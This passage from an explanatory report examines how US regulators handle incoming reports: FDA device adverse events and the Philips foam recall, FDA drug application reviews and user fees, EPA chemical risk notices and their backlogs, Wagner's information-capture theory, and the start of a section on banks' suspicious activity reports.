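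Late reports often arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7 percent of the total, and the FDA received them all in the month when the company recalled the device. A batch like this comes too late to help detect the defect and arrives when staff are busy with the recall.

The true share of late reports may be higher than the study shows. When manufacturers send a follow-up report, the FDA tells them to replace the date they first learned of the problem, and the public database then shows the new date. ProPublica and the Post-Gazette compared more than 100,000 reports with the original versions and found that the date had changed in one in five. The FDA keeps the earlier versions but does not publish them.

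Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late. A company may be hiding a problem or checking whether an event really happened, but the law excuses neither. The researchers suggest that the FDA use its existing enforcement powers and regularly publish the names of the worst offenders. The agency's enforcement had been weakening before the study appeared, with warning letters to device makers falling from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022.

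### The Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics makes machines that treat sleep apnea by pushing air through a mask. It lined them with polyurethane foam to make them quieter, but the foam can break down in heat and humidity. In June 2010 the company found foam particles in a machine returned by a customer, and it did not tell the FDA for about a decade. By the end of 2014 it had more than 500 such reports that neither the agency nor the public would see for years, according to ProPublica.

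In 2015, Philips received complaints from Japan about crumbling foam. It had the machines there repaired but kept using the foam elsewhere. In 2018, one of its engineers sent the foam's supplier photographs of the material breaking apart. The company opened a formal investigation in 2019 and announced a recall in June 2021, which eventually involved as many as 15 million devices worldwide. It had withheld more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. Philips says it originally judged that it did not need to report them and later handed them over out of caution.

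Philips did send some complaints. Between 2011 and April 2021 the FDA received hundreds of reports of contamination in the machines, including 30 that described degrading foam. The first mentioned a black substance in a ventilator's air path. The reporters found no evidence that the FDA acted on any of them.

The FDA says its staff read all complaints, but it did not say when. The claim may be true if reading means a quick look. At one minute each, 3 million reports would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people. Following up even a small share would take far longer.

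The agency also says that the general contamination could have come from outside the machines, and that none of the foam complaints described harm to a patient. Each report may well have looked minor to its reader. The repetition was the evidence of a problem, but with three foam reports a year, a reader might not have remembered the previous one. However, the FDA had co-hosted a meeting on ventilator safety in 2014 that discussed how material packed inside the machines could get into patients' airways.

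This case is a serious problem for Shapiro's proposal. Reports of crumbling foam that mention no injury are malfunction reports, so a system limited to deaths and injuries would have excluded the 30 clearest warnings the FDA had.

The FDA received many more reports after the recall. MassDevice reported a total of 105,000 since April 2021, including 385 reports of deaths, and the number of death reports later passed 500. These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone. Philips maintains that its tests show the machines are unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but the FDA has disputed the company's safety claims. In 2024 Philips agreed to stop selling new sleep apnea machines in the United States.

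### Acting on a known defect

After a recall begins, the FDA still has to check that the manufacturer has repaired or removed the devices. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined this stage. The FDA oversaw 3,934 recalls between fiscal 2020 and 2024, all started voluntarily by manufacturers. The agency can order a recall but rarely does.

The FDA closes a recall once officials are satisfied that the manufacturer made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It aims to do this within three months of the manufacturer finishing the work. The FDA could not meet this goal in any of the five years, and officials said they did not have enough staff. When closures are late, the FDA takes longer to find out which manufacturers have not made these efforts. A late closure does not necessarily leave patients with a dangerous device, since the manufacturer may have done everything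 properly.

Officials told GAO that for certain recalls the FDA cannot require the manufacturer to follow its recommendations on how to carry out the recall, a limit that more staff would not remove. The company and the agency may then give patients and hospitals different information. GAO recommended that HHS plan the workforce for recalls and consider whether the FDA needs more authority. HHS accepted the first recommendation and was still considering the second.

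### Screening for unusual pairs

A person reading reports one at a time can easily miss a pattern, so the FDA also uses statistical screening software to find products and events that appear together in reports unusually often. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention an event with the share for all other drugs.

Suppose a database contains these reports:

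| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the reports for drug A (30/1,000) and 1 percent for the other drugs (1,000/100,000), so the ratio is 3. A common rule of thumb flags a drug-event pair if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the excess, of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 39, so the software would flag the pair and a reviewer would look at the 30 cases. The FDA's statisticians use a refinement that pulls ratios towards 1 when there are few reports, because one or two stray reports can otherwise produce a huge ratio for a rare event.

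A ratio of 3 describes what people report, which several things can distort, so it does not mean that drug A triples the risk of liver failure.

A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same event. If 15 of the 30 liver failure reports are duplicates, drug A has 15 distinct cases in 985 reports, or about 1.5 percent. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the pair no longer qualifies.

Publicity can inflate a drug's ratio for one side effect and hide a problem with another. Suppose that 30 of drug A's 1,000 reports concern liver failure, compared with 1 percent for other drugs, which gives a ratio of 3. A newspaper then links the drug to liver failure, and doctors and lawyers send in 70 older cases that nobody had reported. Drug A now has 100 liver failure reports out of 1,070, and the ratio rises to 9.3, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Suppose also that 20 of the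 original 1,000 reports concerned kidney injury, compared with 1 percent for other drugs, a ratio of 2. Adding 1,000 liver failure reports to the original 1,000 would halve kidney injury's share and lower its ratio to 1. The rush of reports after the Philips recall could have had either effect on comparisons between breathing machines.

The calculation does not include how many people took the drug. If a million people did, 30 cases of liver failure would be a rate of 3 per 100,000. If only 10,000 did, the rate would be 300 per 100,000, but the ratio would still be 3. For devices, the Institute of Medicine found usually no reliable information on how many were in use. Glucose meters had the most reports in the alternative summary programme, 2.4 million, but many people with diabetes use one several times a day, so the count alone is little evidence of how safe the meters are.

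Screening also produces many false alarms because it tests so many pairs of drugs and events. With 1,000 drugs and 1,000 kinds of event, there are a million pairs. If chance and reporting habits pushed 1 percent of the pairs with no causal link over the threshold, reviewers would have nearly 10,000 false signals to investigate.

Screening might have caught the problem with the Philips foam. Thirty reports is more than enough for the rule of thumb, and few other devices contain foam that can crumble, so the ratio might have been very high. But software can only count reports together if they carry the same label. People described the problem as black powder, dust, contamination or tangled foam, so the 30 reports could have ended up in several categories unless someone had coded them alike.

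Better data would help more than a better formula. Everhart and colleagues recommend recording each device's unique identifier in insurance claims and health records, so that researchers can count how many patients use a device and how many are harmed. The FDA gave a nonprofit $3 million in 2016 to start building such a system, but the system was still not in place in 2023. The nonprofit said the work would need up to $50 million a year.

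A more modest option is to train the people who report. In its MedSun network, the FDA worked with risk managers trained to recognise device problems at 350 hospitals and other facilities. In 2007, 252 of these facilities reported an adverse event, compared with 267 of the thousands outside the network. Facilities that join may be more conscientious to begin with, so the training probably does not explain the whole difference.

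### New software in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a generative AI assistant for its staff, and listed summarising adverse events among its uses. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases. FAERS was among the first to move, and the agency planned to move MAUDE by the end of May. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. It also promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly.

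AEMS has AI tools that digitise reports and remove personal details from them. These should speed up data entry and publication, but they do not interpret the reports. The FDA also plans better analytics and searches across different kinds of product. It intends to put consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions in the same system, which could prevent some of the failures in the Abbott case, where complaints sat in separate databases and an unattended inbox.

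Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system does not change what companies have to report. They can still file late or leave out a model number, and faster publication will not fix either problem. The FDA's launch announcement gives the expected savings in dollars but no target for how soon an analyst should read a report. The 2009 auditors found some of the worst delays at that stage.

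## How the FDA reads every new drug application

The FDA has left device reports unread for months, but it reviews every complete application to sell a new drug. These applications often run to 100,000 pages or more. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency received 157 of them in fiscal 2025, close to its average of about 149 a year over the previous five years. Just under half were for novel products, meaning biologics and drugs with an active ingredient that the agency had never approved. Most of the rest were for new forms or uses of known ingredients.

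Reviewing an application for a novel product takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. An SEC accountant reviews one annual report about every seven working days. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading 100,000 pages once would take 2,000 hours, about a quarter of the time the FDA spends. Reviewers do not give every page equal attention, because much of an application consists of tables and patient records that they analyse with software, but a specialist examines each kind of evidence.

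### A file in a fixed order

Companies arrange their applications in the common technical document format, which regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on in 2000.

| Module | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms, the proposed label and other documents specific to one country | Project managers and labelling staff |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence in modules 3 to 5 | The whole team |
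| 3 | Ingredients, manufacturing, and tests of quality and shelf life | Chemists and manufacturing specialists |
| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | Pharmacologists and toxicologists |
| 5 | Reports of human studies, with data on individual patients | Doctors, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists |

The format puts summaries before the full reports. Module 2 contains a clinical overview of about 30 pages, in which the company argues that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a longer summary of results from all the trials. Module 5 holds the full trial reports. A reviewer who doubts a sentence in the overview can trace it to the trial and then to the data on individual patients.

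A fixed order also lets specialists work at the same time. A toxicologist goes straight to module 4 in every application, and reviewers can spot a missing study in the first few weeks because its heading is empty. The format mainly saves time for experts, since it does not shorten an application or explain it to people without the right training.

The data on individual patients matter at least as much as the format. Companies submit each patient's measurements and adverse events from their main trials, along with the original case forms for patients who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. FDA statisticians can rerun the company's analysis and see whether the drug still appears to work if, for example, they count everyone who dropped out as a failure. SEC reviewers normally see a company's totals but not the transactions behind them.

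### The review team and its power to refuse

A project manager coordinates the team, each discipline writes its own review, and a senior official weighs the reviews and signs the decision. The Madoff examiners never consulted the SEC's investment adviser specialists, whereas the FDA cannot decide on a drug application without a statistician and a toxicologist. FDA staff have often met the company several times during its trials, so they know something about the drug before the application arrives. The fiscal 2024 workload included 12,770 meetings, formal replies and notices to companies.

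The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that is not. The company cannot sell the drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and provided what the law calls substantial evidence that it works. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and resubmit. The FDA received 56 resubmitted applications in fiscal 2025. Priority applications concern serious conditions and promise a significant improvement in treatment. Of the applications from fiscal 2024, the FDA has so far approved 76 percent of priority ones and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round of review.

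### What companies pay and what the money buys

According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the FDA had long backlogs when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, and companies could not predict when the agency would decide on their applications. The Act let the agency charge companies fees, and in return the agency promised to meet target dates. For fiscal 2027, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that requires clinical data and half that for one that does not. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each eligible product already on the market.

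The fees brought in $1.46 billion in fiscal 2025 and covered 77 percent of the cost of the drug review programme, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. About 43 percent of that year's applications, weighted by the fee each would otherwise owe, were exempt from fees, mostly because they concerned rare diseases or came from small businesses filing for the first time.

The money paid for about 4,225 of the programme's 5,153 staff-years, but many of the people it paid for do not review applications. The largest share, 1,224 staff-years, was in the Office of New Drugs, which employs most of the doctors and toxicologists. Another 549 were in the office that employs the statisticians and clinical pharmacologists, and 387 were in drug quality. At the average hours per review, the 157 new applications would need only about 400 staff-years. The other staff advise companies during trials,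 monitor safety, run the programme and review changes to approved drugs, including about 3,450 manufacturing changes in fiscal 2025.

The FDA commits to deciding at least 90 percent of applications by their target dates. In 1997, the target for a standard application fell from 12 months to 10, while the priority target stayed at six. For novel products, the clock now starts after the 60-day completeness check, so companies wait about eight months from submission for a priority decision and about 12 for a standard one.

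The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In fiscal 2025, the median time to approval was eight months for priority applications and 12 for standard ones, although the figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. User fees from drug companies may have shortened reviews mainly by paying for more staff. In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues argued that the number of staff explained the faster approvals better than the source of their pay.

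### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines can also lead reviewers to end their reviews too soon. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, looked for signs of this in drugs' safety records after approval. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the 1992 law, approvals bunched in the weeks before the target date. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

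The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates rest on few events, and the 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them but said that the agency's own records also had errors and that the conclusions held after correction, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the revised data, 88 drugs were approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15 percent of them, or about 13, later had a severe safety problem. A few errors could change this rate noticeably, since reclassifying four of the 13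 as having no such problem would lower it to about 10 percent.

Better records would not settle whether the deadlines caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous safety data may take all the available time and also be more likely to cause harm later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues modelled how the timing of decisions responds to a deadline in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (2007), but a model of timing cannot fully separate the effects of haste from those of a difficult application. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that the link between deadlines and later problems also appeared when they included safety alerts. They suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

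Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at these times have more reported adverse effects. This timing makes haste a more plausible explanation, because it is hard to see why difficult cases would tend to finish just before a holiday. However, the number of adverse event reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a drug is.

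A reviewer with unlimited time would also miss some safety problems. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 percent chance of producing even one case. The FDA therefore still needs the adverse event reports that it has struggled to read.

Since fiscal 2013, the review clock for novel products has started after the completeness check, which gives reviewers about two more months, so the older results may overstate the current risk. Decisions still come close to the deadline. Of the priority applications for novel products that the FDA both received and approved in fiscal 2025, only one was approved more than a month before the deadline.

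### Fewer staff, same deadlines

The FDA's drug centre lost 1,093 employees in fiscal 2025 and its biologics centre lost 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The drug centre ended the year with 4,951 people, 18 percent fewer than at the start, and the biologics centre with 1,149, down 16 percent. One analyst calculated that the remaining staff would have to be 20 percent more productive to do the same work.

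The deadlines had hardly suffered by 30 September 2025, when the year ended.

| Application | Target | On time, fiscal 2024 | On time so far, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, priority | 6 months after completeness check | 38 of 40 | 18 of 18 |
| Novel, standard | 10 months after completeness check | 27 of 29 | 4 of 4 |
| Other, priority | 6 months from receipt | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Other, standard | 10 months from receipt | 46 of 47 | 11 of 11 |

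In *It's About Time*, Silverman and Pham (2026) likewise found that the agency met nearly all its goals for novel products in 2025. But more than half of the departures came in the last quarter of the fiscal year, when most of that year's applications were still under review, so these figures are an early test. They are also a limited measure of quality, because a rejection by the target date counts as on time, and the FDA can extend the date by three months if a company submits major new information.

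The strain was easier to see in work with less prominent deadlines. For fiscal 2025 the FDA was meeting 24 of its 31 procedural goals, which cover meetings with companies and similar tasks. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials said that departures were slowing contact with the agency and weakening its advice, especially for small firms. The SEC similarly put companies waiting to raise money ahead of annual report reviews. Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers* goes further, reporting that the agency has struggled to finish reviews on time.

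Staffing has been slow to recover. Departures from the drug centre still outnumbered new hires in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, and that a lawyer who follows it expected the shortages to continue. Many of the managers who took early retirement had decades of experience, and one observer quoted in PharmaVoice thinks their loss will hurt most when an application is unlike earlier ones.

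### Which features make full review possible

The FDA can read every new drug application mainly because it receives so few. If each of the 7,400 annual reports that companies file with the SEC took 7,849 hours to review, the work would occupy about 28,000 people, and the SEC's programme has fewer than 300. Drug applications are few partly because each one follows years of trials and can cost millions of dollars to file. A company therefore has little reason to submit one defensively, whereas an adverse event report costs little to send and is often required by law.

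The standard file matters less than having a large review team. The FDA reviewed whole applications before the common technical document existed, and analysts failed to read device manufacturers' reports even though they came on standard forms. A fixed order makes a large team more efficient, but it doesn't help an agency that lacks one.

User fees pay for most of that team, and a formula raises the revenue target when the forecast workload grows. But fees cannot increase capacity if the government is cutting jobs, as it was in 2025. The FDA collected 6 percent more in fees that year than the year before while its headcount fell, and its unspent balance grew from $297 million to $414 million. Under the workload formula, the drug centre was supposed to add four reviewers that year, but it hired one.

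Critics have warned since 1992 that fees make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. About half of the agency's budget now comes from various fees, according to RAPS. A company pays for its drug application whether or not the FDA approves it, and the annual product fees divide a fixed revenue target among the products on the market. An extra approval therefore lowers each product's share instead of raising the total, which contradicts the simplest version of this worry, that the FDA earns more by approving more drugs. The law also requires a minimum level of tax-funded spending.

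Dependence is a more realistic concern when the fees come up for renewal. Congress must renew them every five years, and the FDA first negotiates its performance goals with industry. The current authority expires in September 2027, so a long dispute could threaten thousands of salaries. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 keep the same review targets. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), they would also let the agency extend a target date once at its discretion, which might relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues studied. Industry has good reason to bargain over speed, and no party in the negotiations has an equally strong financial interest in thoroughness.

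Because the burden of proof is on the applicant, a drug stays off the market if the FDA ignores its application, and the company complains to the agency and to Congress. If the FDA ignores an adverse event report, the product stays on sale, and the patients at risk may never learn of the warning. Proposals to require approval of AI models before release would give developers the same reason to demand an answer. Pressure from applicants gets applications read, but it also encourages quick decisions, which the deadline studies suggest can somewhat reduce safety.

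## Chemical risk notices at the Environmental Protection Agency

Unlike a drug applicant, a company that warns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about one of its own chemicals has little reason to want a quick reply. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires any business that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. A business is exempt only if it knows the EPA already has the information.

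EPA guidance defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern, given how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. Companies should file a notice within 30 calendar days. The law requires the EPA to publish the emissions data in its Toxics Release Inventory but not these notices, though the agency has long published them too.

The EPA receives few notices by the standards of other regulators. Its latest estimate is 552 a year, up from 343 in the previous estimate (Federal Register, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). In 2022, the FDA received device reports at a rate of more than 552 every two hours. Companies spend about 50 hours on each EPA notice.

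### From the company to the assessor

Companies file notices online or by post. The notices range from short memos to complete laboratory studies and often contain preliminary data on substances not yet in commercial production. The EPA stores each notice in an internal database called the Chemical Information System. According to the EPA (2022), electronic notices are available there immediately and paper ones typically within two days. The agency also enters details such as the dose, the species tested and the harmful effect in another internal database, and may ask a contractor to summarise the more detailed studies.

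Risk assessors are the main users of these notices. For a chemical already on the market, a notice is one piece of evidence in a formal evaluation. New chemicals often have no test data, so assessors look for a tested chemical with a similar structure and infer the new one's risks from it. A notice about one chemical can therefore matter years later in the review of another, if the assessor can find it.

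### The notices that stopped appearing

The EPA used to post notices on ChemView, its public chemical database. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between January 2019 and November 2021, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). Two EPA employees told the outlet that the agency had received at least 1,240 notices in that period. The number of chemicals is probably lower than the headline's 1,240, because a company can file several notices about one substance.

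The EPA said that a single employee had posted the notices by hand and had retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy making submissions about new chemicals more transparent, which the agency's head had promised a senator. The Intercept reported that some of the staff who had posted notices went to work on an online tool, known inside the agency as the "pizza tracker", that lets companies follow their applications. The EPA acknowledged prioritizing the tracking work but denied moving money specifically from one task to the other.

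The more serious allegation was that the EPA's own assessors could not easily use the notices. The two employees, both scientists, said the notices were only in an internal database that was hard to search, not in the databases assessors used most. One said that notices were going into "a black hole" and that nobody evaluated them. The EPA denied this. It said staff promptly reviewed every notice and routinely used the notices in assessments, but conceded that the database could be cumbersome.

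Later evidence supports part of the scientists' account. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit of the new chemicals programme, *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), found that the programme's record systems lacked a global search function. In about nine months, the auditors also received 19 emails saying that applications in the EPA's systems for confidential data were down, 16 of them during working hours. The audit did not examine the risk notices, so it does not show whether staff evaluated them.

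Posting notices had not guaranteed attention either. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent the EPA 16 notices about GenX, which it had introduced to replace a compound found to cause cancer and thyroid disease. The studies in the notices showed that GenX caused many of the same problems in laboratory animals. The notices were in ChemView when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016, but the EPA had taken no action and appeared to be unaware of them. In October 2021 the agency concluded that GenX was very toxic, in assessments based largely on DuPont's notices. By then the chemical had got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

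Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents whistleblowers, sued for the missing notices in January 2022. PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) reports that the EPA began posting them again later that month. By November the EPA (2022) had published more than 3,300 records of notices submitted between January 2019 and 20 December 2021, and it aimed to post new ones within a week. That is more than two and a half times the press figure of 1,240. The EPA did not explain the difference, but one notice may produce several records, and the press figure was a minimum.

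### The second backlog

Even after the EPA resumed posting notices, many were not reaching the staff who needed them. In October 2025 the agency announced that a team had cleared a separate backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing to other offices (EPA, 2025). The backlog had been growing for four years, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2021 assurance that it reviewed every notice promptly, although most of the backlog probably built up later.

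The team marked 920 notices as high interest and sent them to colleagues around the agency. About 65 contacts now receive notifications, and an automated system emails staff each week about new notices relevant to their work. These are inexpensive ways to get notices to the people who can use them. The review need not have been a large job. At an hour each, one person could review 3,000 notices in about a year and a half, though full laboratory studies would take longer.

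In its April 2026 estimate, the EPA said that it screens every notice to identify priorities and referrals, and that a notice does not necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action. Non-confidential notices now go onto ChemView automatically. The 2025 announcement set no target for how soon an official should read a notice.

### Late reviews of new chemicals

The assessors who might use the notices have been badly short of time. Since 2016 the EPA has had to decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk before a company can manufacture it. The law gives the agency 90 days for each review, with extensions of up to 90 more. The EPA told its inspector general that before 2016 it typically completed reviews for only about 20 percent of submissions and dropped the rest. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) measured how long the reviews took.

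| Year completed | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022 (to mid-May) | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The table groups reviews by the year the EPA finished them, so clearing old cases makes a year look worse. The EPA also says it missed almost none of these deadlines, because companies agreed to pause the review period. But a company that needs the agency's permission can't easily refuse.

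The EPA office responsible for new and existing chemicals had 305 staff in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had only two human health assessors. In fiscal 2024, the EPA received 192 submissions about new chemicals, somewhat more than the number of drug applications the FDA receives. It also received 242 requests for exemptions. User fees pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, but fees from chemical companies can cover no more than 25 percent of the EPA's costs for its chemical work. Those fees brought in only about $42 million from fiscal 2019 to 2022.

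Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for *New Chemicals Program* (2025) had experienced delays. Some delays arose because companies sent too little information. When data arrive late, the EPA often has to redo its risk assessment, sometimes more than once for the same chemical, which can add months. The agency's guidance also contributed to the difficulty. The inspector general found that 36 of 52 internal guidance documents were out of date, and some manufacturers told GAO that they did not know what the EPA wanted.

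The situation has improved little. On 28 May 2026, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review were past the 90-day limit and 307 had waited for more than a year, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group that wants faster decisions. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) still lists chemical reviews among the agency's most serious problems. Bogardus's *Reorg may hinder EPA's mission, watchdog says* (2026) reports that thousands of employees have left the agency. Pressure from applicants leads to timely reviews at the FDA, which has the staff to respond, but at the EPA it drew staff away from the risk notices and reviews were still late.

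### Wagner's theory of information capture

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames the law more than the agency for information overload, because the law gives companies and other participants good reasons to send too much. Wagner developed the theory from the EPA's rules on pollution and toxic substances. When an agency proposes a rule, it must consider every comment it receives. Wagner calls the problem "filter failure" because nothing limits the number, length or technicality of the comments, and commenters do not have to sift their material first or pay for the time officials spend on it.

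Sending too much therefore costs little, and it can also benefit the sender. Courts generally let a party challenge a rule only if it commented on the proposal, so lawyers advise clients to put every conceivable objection on the record, with evidence for each. A long, specialised submission influences which issues officials spend their time on and raises costs for opponents, who have to read and answer it. A company can win by wearing its opponents down, without convincing anyone. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when nobody intends to manipulate the process.

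Congress provided one filter by telling agencies to explain each rule in a "concise general statement". But Wagner points out that courts have faulted these statements only for containing too little. Judges also take a "hard look" at whether an agency dealt properly with the evidence and objections, so officials are safest documenting an answer to everything. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the page count, margins and even font size of briefs to protect themselves from excess.

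Less wealthy participants suffer most. Groups that represent the general public depend on donors, who need to see results they can understand. As a rule becomes more technical, taking part costs more and gives these groups less to show their donors, so some drop out, occasionally midway. The agency then loses the opponents who would have tested the industry's facts and identified the important issues, and most threats to sue come from industry. Older theories of capture describe companies winning officials over with favours or the prospect of a job, but information capture can succeed even when officials dislike the outcome.

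In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters directly examined participation in setting the EPA's air-toxics standards. Industry dominated both the informal contacts before the EPA proposed a rule and the public comments afterwards, and public-interest groups took no part in many of the rulemakings. The theory predicts this imbalance, but the groups' lack of money could also explain it, even if industry's comments were brief.

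Wagner's main reform would have courts defer more to an agency when a broad range of interests had taken part in making a rule, and presume against a party that had dominated the process and then sued. The government could also appoint advocates for the missing interests or subsidise their participation, and could require participants to filter what they submit. More boldly, Wagner proposes that a small team of agency experts draft the first version of a rule in isolation from lobbyists and lawyers, and that neutral peer reviewers check it. Wagner would also set companies with competing interests against each other, so that they have a reason to expose useful facts.

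Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, agrees that overload is real and deters participation. But Learner, who heads an environmental law group, thinks Wagner makes agencies and advocates sound too helpless. Trial judges use case management orders to keep the parties to the relevant issues, and agencies could train officials to run rulemakings similarly. Advocates with little money can concentrate on their best arguments and find rich allies, as environmental groups did when they joined makers of pollution control equipment to argue for stricter mercury limits. Learner calls the isolated team of experts unwise and probably illegal, and expects the change to judicial review to take many years.

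These corrections are useful, but Learner's examples come from groups that managed to stay in the contest, so they offer little evidence about groups that gave up or never joined.

### Flooding, caution or neglect

Wagner's theory is about comments on proposed rules and fits the risk notices poorly. A company that comments on a rule is arguing for its interests, whereas a notice is closer to an admission. A firm might bury a serious warning among trivial ones, but the whole industry sends only about 11 notices a week, which would make that difficult. The scientists who spoke to The Intercept complained about how the EPA handled the notices, not about the number of notices it received.

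Caution more plausibly explains some of the volume. A company must report once the evidence "reasonably supports" a conclusion of substantial risk, so it may file based on one early study. The EPA did not mark about two-thirds of the backlog as high interest, which is consistent with cautious filing, but a legally required notice can also tell the agency little that is new. Nearly a third of the notices were of high interest. That does not mean the chemicals proved dangerous, but it made the notices far more useful to read than a set of reports in which one in a thousand matters.

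Neglect by the agency is the best explanation for the worst failures. The agency let a public service depend on one employee, left notices unrouted for years, and did not act on GenX studies in its own public database. The staff shortage makes some of these failures understandable, but it is a weaker excuse for taking until 2025 to set up weekly emails.

Companies do add to the EPA's work by claiming confidentiality. For decades they routinely removed the chemical's name from the public version of a notice, which made the warning almost useless to outsiders. In 2010 the EPA said it would review these claims and publish the names when the claims were not legitimate, and the industry objected. Staff need training and clearance to see the confidential versions, and the agency has to keep them separate from the public ones. Claims made under the 2016 amendments expire after ten years unless companies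 renew them, so in 2026 the EPA also had to start sending expiry notices, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. Wagner counts secrecy as a way of imposing information costs on others, so this part of the theory applies to the notices even though the part about flooding does not.

Filters could also help the EPA if they moved work from the agency to the companies. A company that files a notice already knows the species, dose and effect in its study, and could enter them in standard fields, much as polluters do in electronic water-discharge reports. EPA staff would have less to copy out. A page limit would be a mistake, because assessors need the full study to judge whether a result is sound.

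## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

The EPA receives about 550 notices of substantial chemical risk a year. Financial businesses in the United States file about that many reports of suspicious transactions every hour, day and night. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for combating money laundering (moving illegal proceeds to hide their origin). FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that investigators across the government can search.

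### Two kinds of report

A currency transaction report (CTR) requires little judgement. A bank, casino or money transmitter must file one when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and had not adjusted it for inflation as of 2024.

Criminals can avoid these reports by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones (structuring). Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction suggests a crime. The minimum amount is $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Regulators left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to escape notice (Előd Takáts, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2006).

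Banks can be fined for failing to file SARs, but not for reporting an innocent customer, as one did when it reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. In 2004 and 2005, three banks were fined between $24 million and $50 million for failing to file. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three penalties for breaches of the reporting laws, which total over $1.3 billion and include one against TD Bank. Filing may also protect the bank. Experts told BuzzFeed News that a bank that has flagged a transaction can then process it and profit from it with little risk of prosecution.

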